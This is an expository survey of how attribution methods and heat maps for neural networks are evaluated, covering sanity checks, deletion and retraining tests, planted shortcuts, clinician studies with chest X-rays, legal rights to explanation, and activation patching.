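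Researchers designed tasks in which the maps for a trained and an untrained network ought to differ. In one, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only objects from the espresso's group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. Plain gradients did the same, so this test gave no reason to prefer one method over the other. The evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. For ordinary photographs of a single object, a user still couldn't tell a trained network from an untrained one by looking at the guided backpropagation map.

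Test results also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomized three networks that locate objects in photographs and graded the change in the maps by eye on 15 images. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both scored 7 with the EfficientDet-D0 detector, but 1 and 5 respectively with Faster R-CNN, an older detector. Guided backpropagation scored higher with EfficientDet-D0 partly because that detector has no max(0, z) units, so the method has no negative signals to delete and behaves like the ordinary gradient.

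Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two deeper problems. One is that noise scores well. Maps pass the test by changing, and researchers often measure the change with an index of image similarity. Two unrelated patterns of random dots have an index close to zero, which counts as a nearly perfect score. A program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would therefore pass. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so this may explain part of their good results.

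The other problem is that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map will leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. In ResNet-34, an image network in which each block adds its output to its input, the logits remained clearly correlated with the originals after Binder and colleagues randomized a layer. A faithful map of such a network should also stay similar.

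They then ran a different test, replacing the highest-scoring regions of an image with a blurred copy and measuring the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which nearly reverses the ranking from the randomization test.

An attribution method fails the randomization test if its map stays the same after the network's weights are randomized. When the whole network is randomized and the trained network depends on something the random one doesn't, a map that stays the same can't help anyone debug the trained network. Failure after randomizing only a few layers is much weaker evidence against the method. Passing shows only that the map changes, as a map of random dots would too. The test can therefore rule out a method for some purpose, but it can't rank the methods that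 pass.

### Deleting what the map highlights

If a map correctly identifies the words behind a prediction, deleting them should weaken the prediction, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned this into two measures in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer:

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x without r)_j

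sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

Here m(x)_j is the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class j for the full text x, and r is the set of highlighted words. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a review is negative. Without the highlighted words it is 30% sure, and with only those words it is 85% sure. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means the highlighted words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

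The toy models show how the two measures work together. The table gives the results at a = b = 1, with inputs deleted by setting them to 0, as before.

| Highlighted | Either-input model: comprehensiveness | Either-input model: sufficiency | Both-inputs model: comprehensiveness | Both-inputs model: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike integrated gradients and Shapley values, these measures can distinguish the two models. But comprehensiveness, like leave-one-out, may be low only because the text contains the same evidence twice.

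When a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the results. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. LIME had the highest value on six of the seven datasets, but this is weaker evidence of faithfulness because LIME, like the test, works by removing words. Attention agreed best with the evidence that people had marked in the film reviews, but this agreement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

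Sarpong and Commey list several non-equivalent definitions of faithfulness, some of which favour particular methods by construction. For example, one definition is completeness, which integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy automatically.

#### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting words or pixels produces inputs unlike those in the model's training data. On DeYoung and colleagues' dataset of medical trial reports, gradients had a sufficiency score of −0.138, meaning that the model was on average more confident when given only scattered words than when given the whole article. That probably reflects how the model responds to fragments more than the importance of the words.

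Hooker and colleagues measured the size of this problem for images. They trained a network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, and it reached 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with 90% of their pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first network had failed largely because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

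Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

Hooker and colleagues showed what retraining adds by using an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They deliberately ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the four useful ones last. When they removed features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the useful ones.

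Researchers built 540 altered image datasets and trained five networks on each. Removing the pixels that gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest hurt accuracy less than removing random pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did no better than random. Two variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary between noisy copies of an image.

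#### Why retraining changes the question

ROAR computes the map from one network and tests it on another. Suppose two columns of a table contain the same information and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map highlights the first column. After ROAR removes that column, the new network learns to use the second and is just as accurate, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network has changed and that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant copies are gone. They suggest removing different amounts and looking for a sudden drop. Such a drop shows that the information was redundant, but not which copy the original network used. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds a dataset's key features more than how well it explains one network.

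*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also use the positions of the missing pixels to classify the image. If a map highlights a whole bird, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further bias in ROAR, which tends to favor blurred heat maps. Blurring a map before running ROAR improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses only the map and so can't add information about the network. Blurring also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant designed to fix some of ROAR's problems.

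Deleting pixels according to a blurred map removes solid patches, which takes more information out of a photograph than removing scattered dots. Song and colleagues showed this on photographs of birds without using any heat map. A retrained network was still right 71% of the time after they deleted half of the pixels at random, but only 28% of the time after they deleted a single random rectangle covering half of the image. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so at least part of these methods' advantage may come from the shape of the deleted regions.

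Song and colleagues also prove that a map with no information about the network can get a better ROAR score than one that identifies the network perfectly. Their example has two inputs, and the label always equals the first. Some networks are said to rely on the first input and others on the second, and the original maps correctly show which input each network uses. Replacing every map with one that highlights the first input erases that information, but it improves the score because ROAR then always deletes the input that equals the label.

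Another way to avoid strange inputs is to train the model on incomplete ones from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this training in its definition of faithfulness. For a stated set of changes to the input, an attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of those changes within a stated margin and the model was trained on inputs with such changes. According to the paper, gradients fail the first condition because slopes don't predict the effects of larger changes, and removal methods fail the second. Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the model it explains, but it can't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

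### Planting a known answer

Classifiers often learn shortcuts. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) mentions film review classifiers that largely ignored the rest of the text when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Attribution methods can contradict each other, which makes it harder for a developer to discover such a shortcut from a heat map. In one review, one method gave "eastwood" the highest score of all the words, while two others gave it the lowest.

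Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which they had planted shortcuts. They took short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies containing made-up tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In the second, a token counted only if another made-up token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decided the label. For the two-token versions, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that neither token was informative by itself.

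Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the shortcut. On test texts whose labels followed the planted rule, they were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. On ordinary texts, the accuracy of the classifiers trained with the shortcut fell by less than one percentage point.

The researchers then measured the share of the planted tokens that each method ranked first or in the top two, depending on the shortcut. The table shows the results on short film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

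| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

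For BERT, gradient length found nearly every planted token, and its lowest score across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut was 0.87. For the LSTM, it typically found only one token of a pair. Gradient times input did better on the LSTM than on BERT, so a developer who had tested the methods on only one kind of network would have chosen badly for the other.

Minor settings mattered as much as the choice of method. On the single-token shortcut in short reviews, BERT's score fell from 0.99 to about 0.4 when Bastings and colleagues averaged the components of a word's gradient instead of taking the gradient's length. In long reviews, integrated gradients found the single token 99% of the time with BERT's mask token as the baseline, 59% with a zero vector, and 28% with the padding token that fills up short texts.

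These results may not fully carry over to classifiers trained normally. A planted token determines the label alone or with one other token, whereas an ordinary film review usually contains many words that each count a little. Shortcuts of one or two words are also easy to show on a heat map. A rule about sentence structure might use many words, and a reader could not recognize it from a few highlights. The scores come from one training run per model, and Bastings and colleagues warn that networks of a different size or depth may behave differently.

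The result of a failed test probably generalizes better than that of a successful one. If a method misses a token that fully determines the label, there is little reason to trust it to find a rating that only partly influences the decision in the same kind of network. A good score makes the method a reasonable choice for finding similar shortcuts, but does not show that it ranks the words of an ordinary review correctly.

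### Tests on language models

Deletion tests are harder to interpret when a model writes text, because the model may be able to produce the same content without the deleted passage. Rezaee and colleagues adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency to this case. They removed the prompt sentences that a method had selected, let the model write a new answer, and used a second model to judge whether the new text still implied the original sentence. On a dataset of biographies, removing the selected sentences had a limited effect whichever method was used, since a language model can fill in plausible facts from memory. This is an instance of the either-input problem in which the model's memory is the second input.

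*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) addresses a different flaw. Some tests avoid a sharp cut between kept and deleted words by treating each score as a probability. A word with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding 80% of the time, and otherwise a vector of zeros replaces it. A method with high scores overall therefore keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while attention and the usual gradient methods kept about 20, so the random scores got a better sufficiency result than any established method in the comparison.

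Huang and Chan raise a method's scores to the same power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.25. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.4. The ranking of the words stays the same, but every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results into one number.

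They compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. Let Δ be the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and Δ₀ the distance when every word in the prompt is blank. Sufficiency is (Δ₀ − Δ)/Δ₀, or zero if that is negative, when the high-scoring words are most likely to be kept. Comprehensiveness is Δ/Δ₀ when the high-scoring words are most likely to be removed. Higher is better for both, unlike in DeYoung and colleagues' version.

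The table gives averages over five datasets, three that require a classification or a yes-or-no answer and two that require longer text. Value zeroing measures the effect of blanking each token in turn. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Llama 8B: sufficiency | Llama 8B: comprehensiveness | Mistral 7B: sufficiency | Mistral 7B: comprehensiveness | Llama 70B: sufficiency | Llama 70B: comprehensiveness |
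|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 | 0.593 | 0.378 |
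| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.377 |

No method is consistently best. Every method in the table beats random scores on sufficiency, but the differences between methods are small and their ranking changes with the model. On comprehensiveness, several established methods do no better than random scores. Attention does worse than random scores on the smaller Llama model but ranks second on the larger one.

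Grad-ELLM has the highest average comprehensiveness on all three models, but for each dataset and model, Huang and Chan had it combine the number of layers that performed best on these same measures. Its lead on the smaller Llama model also depends on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.398, and without that dataset it falls to fourth place. A score above 1 means that blanking part of the prompt changed the prediction more than blanking all of it, so partly blank prompts may still be strange inputs for the model.

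Most of the advantage over random scores appeared only when more than half of the words were kept or removed. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need a lot of context to do the task or the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

Different methods score best in other versions of the test. When Huang and Chan deleted words in order of their scores and counted how often the answer flipped, value zeroing did best on the smaller Llama model and attention did best on Mistral. In another version, they kept the attention weights from the original run, so that deleting a word could not shift attention to other words. On the smaller Llama model, DeepLIFT then had the best sufficiency and value zeroing had the best comprehensiveness. Fixing the weights changes the effect of a deletion, so neither result can simply replace the other.

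Researchers can also test attributions on features inside a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the scores of 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the size of the effects to some extent, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.28, but did not reliably predict their direction. For a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the features, the attributions' correlation with direction was −0.05, compared with 0.41 for the probe's own weights. The scores matched the size of the effects better when the researchers changed a feature only at the last token, the position that the scores described, than when they changed it throughout the text.

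## What people can and cannot do with a heat map

Even a faithful heat map is useful only if it helps someone with a task, such as finding a fault in a model, predicting the model's output or noticing when that output is wrong. Researchers can test this by comparing how well people do the task with and without the map.

### A fault that heat maps revealed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was an older model based on Fisher vectors, which summarize the small visual patterns in an image. Both recognized horses accurately, so their test scores gave no sign of a problem.

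In heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation for the two models, the network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner of the photograph, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. The researchers then checked the data and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Nobody had noticed them before, because people rarely look through every image in a large collection.

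Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of a horse photograph greatly weakened the older model's prediction but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". The researchers had used the heat map to decide where to look, and these edits confirmed that the older model relied on the tag.

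This fault was easy to find because the tag was in a separate part of the image from the horse, was easy to remove, and was something anyone could name and see had nothing to do with horses. A similar fault was also easy to find in a network that had learned to play a pinball video game. Its heat maps did not highlight the flippers, and the researchers found that it scored by nudging the table instead.

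The deep network also had a fault. It recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds at the edges of a photograph to make it square, because the edges of aeroplane pictures are mostly plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They discovered it only with a program that groups similar heat maps, so that a person can check a few groups instead of thousands of maps. They then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

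### Faults that nobody suspects

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can check whether the heat map highlights it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, in which the developer does not know what to look for. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They called a model faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to the class trained with the signal, and sound if it assigned fewer than 10% to that class.

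They first compared the maps by computer, using an image similarity index. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 on this index mean a weak resemblance, and 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one. For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's gradient maps scored 0.65 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. But the sound model's maps of the same X-rays scored 0.56, although that model hardly responded to the tag. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

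Two hundred people then judged dog breed classifiers. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible faults. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. The table gives the median ratings.

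| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The heat maps lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4 or above. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not reject the faulty model, even after a warning. Only the concept scores led people to reject it, and only when they had been told what might be wrong. These scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept such as "stripes", but someone has to think to test that concept. The ratings don't show how many participants identified the fault.

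*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults. The results of Adebayo and colleagues do not rule this out. Even on hand X-rays without the tag, the fault changed the gradient maps, which had a similarity of only 0.37 to the sound model's maps. However, a developer who receives a single trained model usually has no sound copy to compare it with.

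### Where, but not what

A heat map gives each location a score, but an object's colour, texture and shape all occupy the same pixels. If a map highlights a stop sign, the model may be using the red colour, the eight sides or the lettering, and the map could look the same in all three cases. To find out, someone would have to repaint the sign or change its outline and run the model again. Similarly, a map that correctly highlights a blurred, grassy background doesn't show whether the model uses the grass, its colour or its lack of sharpness.

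The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on images in which one class has a marker in the corner. The classifier is right on 98% of test images with the marker but only 63% of those without it. When the marker is present, the brightest point falls on that corner in every Grad-CAM map and 96% of gradient maps. When the marker is absent, the brightest point still falls there in 92% of Grad-CAM maps and 56% of gradient maps.

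A model trained without the marker rarely produces such maps, so a bright corner could alert a developer to the fault. But someone who sees only clean images won't find the marker in them. The map correctly shows that the corner matters to the model, but not what the model was trained to detect there.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Most people who see a heat map want to know whether to believe a prediction, not to find faults in the training data. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes an experiment that separates three abilities: making accurate predictions with a model's help, understanding how the model works, and recognizing where it goes wrong. Participants work with a model of bicycle demand that makes systematic errors because its training data were incomplete. The researchers locate these errors by comparing the model with one trained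 on all the data, so participants can't answer correctly just by knowing about cycling.

Many studies collect opinions instead. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether the maps made them trust it. Such ratings measure how plausible a map is. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a survey in which clinicians saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions. A convincing map could help justify even a wrong decision.

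Studies that measured performance have found small benefits at most. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map raised this to 88.5%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons saw the map last, so practice may have contributed to the gain.

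*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a larger difference. Among experts who could see and correct the concepts behind a prediction, those who also had heat maps reached 81.7% accuracy, against 75% for those without. The study was too small to establish that the maps caused the difference (p = 0.09), but the result is a reason to run a larger one.

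Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Ahmed Alqaraawi and others in which relevance maps improved participants' understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output on new images. In a large study by Giang Nguyen and others, attribution maps were no more effective than showing people similar training images.

Part of the difficulty is that people can find even a completely accurate explanation hard to use. In another experiment that Adebayo and colleagues cite, participants saw a linear model of house prices and its coefficients but still struggled to identify the model's mistakes.

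Other forms of explanation may be easier to use. The medical imaging review rates a study of 118 non-experts as the most rigorous it found. Participants saw LIME maps, relevance maps or counterfactual images (similar pictures that get a different answer). Counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, perhaps partly because they show what would have to change as well as where. But questionnaires can't establish that people would also have caught more errors.

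### Heat maps of chest X-rays

Developers of medical software often show a heat map beside a prediction so that a doctor can notice when the model relies on the wrong part of an image. For this to work, the map should highlight the disease when the model is right and something else when it is wrong.

#### Whether the map finds the disease

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on X-rays to set the standard, and three others outlined them for comparison. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its regions overlapped with the standard 26.6% less than the comparison radiologists' regions did. Its brightest point fell inside the standard outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose.

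The gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap with the standard was 76.2% worse than the radiologists'. On two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists'.

A prediction can be right even when the heat map highlights the wrong place. The model scored 0.969 at recognizing support devices such as tubes and wires, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the map's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Either the model used other signs that a device was present, or Grad-CAM failed to show what it used. Saporta and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell which explains poor results like this.

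#### Whether the map reveals errors

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heat maps distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both models at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on more than 300,000 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models reported were false alarms, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

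For each map, they calculated how strongly the highlighting was concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the picture. They compared this with the model's margin, which is how far its score lies above the threshold for reporting a finding. A useful measure should be higher for correct findings than for false alarms.

At the training hospital, the concentration measure ranked a correct finding above a false alarm 48% of the time for the convolutional network and 52% for the transformer, which is about chance. The margin did so 65% and 66% of the time. In Hanoi, the convolutional network's maps were informative, at 62%, but the margin was still better, at 69%.

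Adding the concentration measure to the model's confidence did not meaningfully improve error detection at any site, and made it worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi. At the training hospital, among findings with similar confidence, those with maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be false alarms, so the combined measure treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, the relation was reversed. A user who learned to read the maps at one hospital could have drawn the wrong conclusions at another for the same reason.

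The convolutional network's maps highlighted the chest about equally strongly whether the network was right or wrong, so a false alarm usually came with a plausible map, even though these maps had passed a randomization test. Chapagai and colleagues also point out that networks of this kind average their last grid of values over all positions. This makes the class activation map (a close relative of Grad-CAM) just the class score spread over the image, so it can't provide independent evidence about whether that score is right.

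No doctors took part in this study, and concentration on the chest is a crude measure. It would count a map as good even if the map highlighted a healthy part of the lung, which a radiologist might notice.

#### Whether clinicians notice a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomized experiment in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They used written case descriptions and chest X-rays to judge whether each patient with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

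Each clinician saw nine cases, according to the trade publication The Hospitalist. Two cases had no model prediction, six included a prediction, and one included advice from an imaginary colleague. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased ones. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

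Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell from there.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The maps for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the illness, such as low-density bones in patients over 80. Jabbour had expected clinicians to see this and disregard the predictions, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 points without the maps.

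The maps did not show that the model was using age. A clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, realize that they had no bearing on pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. The experiment was an online survey, and clinicians saw only six cases with a model, so they had little chance to learn how it behaved. Doctors who use the same software every day might do better, or they might just come to trust it more.

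When Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag on the horse photographs, they had many maps and a second model for comparison, and they could edit the images and rerun both models. A clinician with one patient and one map usually has none of these advantages. Heat maps therefore seem better suited to testing a model before a hospital adopts it than to catching its errors on individual patients.

### What the law asks for

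Someone turned down by an automated system may have a legal right to an explanation. Laws differ on whether the explanation must give the main factors in the decision, describe how the system used them, or offer something the person can act on.

#### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy. In her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because the person must be able to understand the explanation. Its main purpose is to let them contest the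 decision.

The credit assessment company told CK her score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the company arrived at the score. The information also suggested that she had very good credit, although the assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

A bare list of attribution scores is open to much the same objection, because it doesn't explain how the system got from the criteria to the result. An unfaithful list also would not describe the procedure actually applied. A list can still show which criteria counted most in a form that people can understand, and the Court wants companies to find simple ways to state their criteria.

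To contest the decision, CK might also want to know whether a different address would have changed it. The proofs about attribution show that integrated gradients and Shapley values may not reveal this, but the company could find out by changing the address and running its system again.

#### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The leasing industry association Leaseurope notes that high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

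Attribution scores can help explain the main elements of the decision by showing which data most influenced the system's output. They can't show the system's role, which depends on matters outside the model, such as whether a bank employee reviewed the output or just followed it. The article, as summarized there, does not explicitly require the bank to say what change would have led to a different decision.

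It is now less clear when people can start relying on this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. An amendment adopted that summer postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the main duties attached to them. These rules will apply to credit assessment and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 was not itself postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before then.

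#### Refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. This requirement is the closest match to what attribution provides, because a lender can list the factors that lowered the applicant's score most. The law does not require the lender to say what would have led to approval.

The list still depends on the choice of baseline. An applicant's main problem might be a short credit history when the baseline is the average applicant, but debt when it is applicants who only just qualified. Applicants may also take the reasons as advice, which can be a mistake. If high debt and a recent default are each enough for a refusal, both can correctly appear on the list, but paying off the debt alone would not get the applicant the loan.

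## From influential inputs to the computation inside the network

A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might first work out the state and then its capital, or it might have memorized the answer. A heat map that highlights "Dallas" and "capital" would be correct in both cases. Researchers have to change values inside the network to tell the two cases apart.

### One function, two networks

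Two small networks can both compute the either-input model, min(1, a+b), with a single hidden unit each:

- The shortfall network computes 1 − max(0, 1−a−b). Its hidden unit measures how far the inputs fall short of 1, and the output is 1 minus that shortfall.
- The excess network computes a + b − max(0, a+b−1). Its hidden unit measures how far the inputs exceed 1, and the output is their sum minus that excess.

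The two networks give the same output for all values of a and b. At a = b = 1, with zeros as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore give (0.5, 0.5) for both networks. But the hidden unit is 0 in the shortfall network and 1 in the excess network. Forcing it to 0 leaves the shortfall network's output at 1 and raises the excess network's output to 2.

Sundararajan and colleagues want every attribution method to produce identical scores for networks with identical outputs, a property they call implementation invariance. Gradients have this property because a derivative depends only on the function, and integrated gradients have it because they average gradients. Shapley values have it because they use only the model's outputs. Michiels and colleagues prove that their causal version of integrated gradients also has it, as long as the causal graph and the assumed relations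 between features stay fixed.

Two networks that compute the same function by different steps therefore get the same scores, so these scores can't show which steps a network took.

The argument doesn't cover methods that use the network's structure, such as LRP, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation. At a = b = 1, guided backpropagation gives (0, 0) for the shortfall network and (1, 1) for the excess network, but nobody could work out from these numbers what either hidden unit does. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes an image classifier whose output depends on only one cell in a grid of pictures. Adding a layer that brings in the other cells and then cancels them out leaves every output unchanged. A version of LRP that counts only positive weights then assigns nearly all the relevance to cells that can't affect the output. We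 may therefore still learn little about a network's steps from scores that depend on its implementation.

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent one function with several sets of weights, and that training may produce any of them. Two large networks trained separately will probably disagree on some input, so assuming that they compute exactly the same function is an idealization. The conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption, since even models with different functions can have the same scores, as the either-input and both-inputs models do.

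For many purposes, implementation invariance is an advantage. If two versions of a credit model give every applicant the same score, an applicant has no reason to care which one the bank runs. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) warns that without this property, attribution scores may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure. But the network's internal steps matter to someone who wants to repair it, or to check whether it calculates an answer or looks it up.

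### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a network with the value from another run. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on a clean input and record its activations.
2. Run it on a changed input that leads to a different answer.
3. Run the changed input again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards the clean answer.

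For example, the clean prompt might ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the changed prompt might name Oakland instead. The output to measure is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". Suppose this difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the changed run and 2 after the swap. The recovered share is then

(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75

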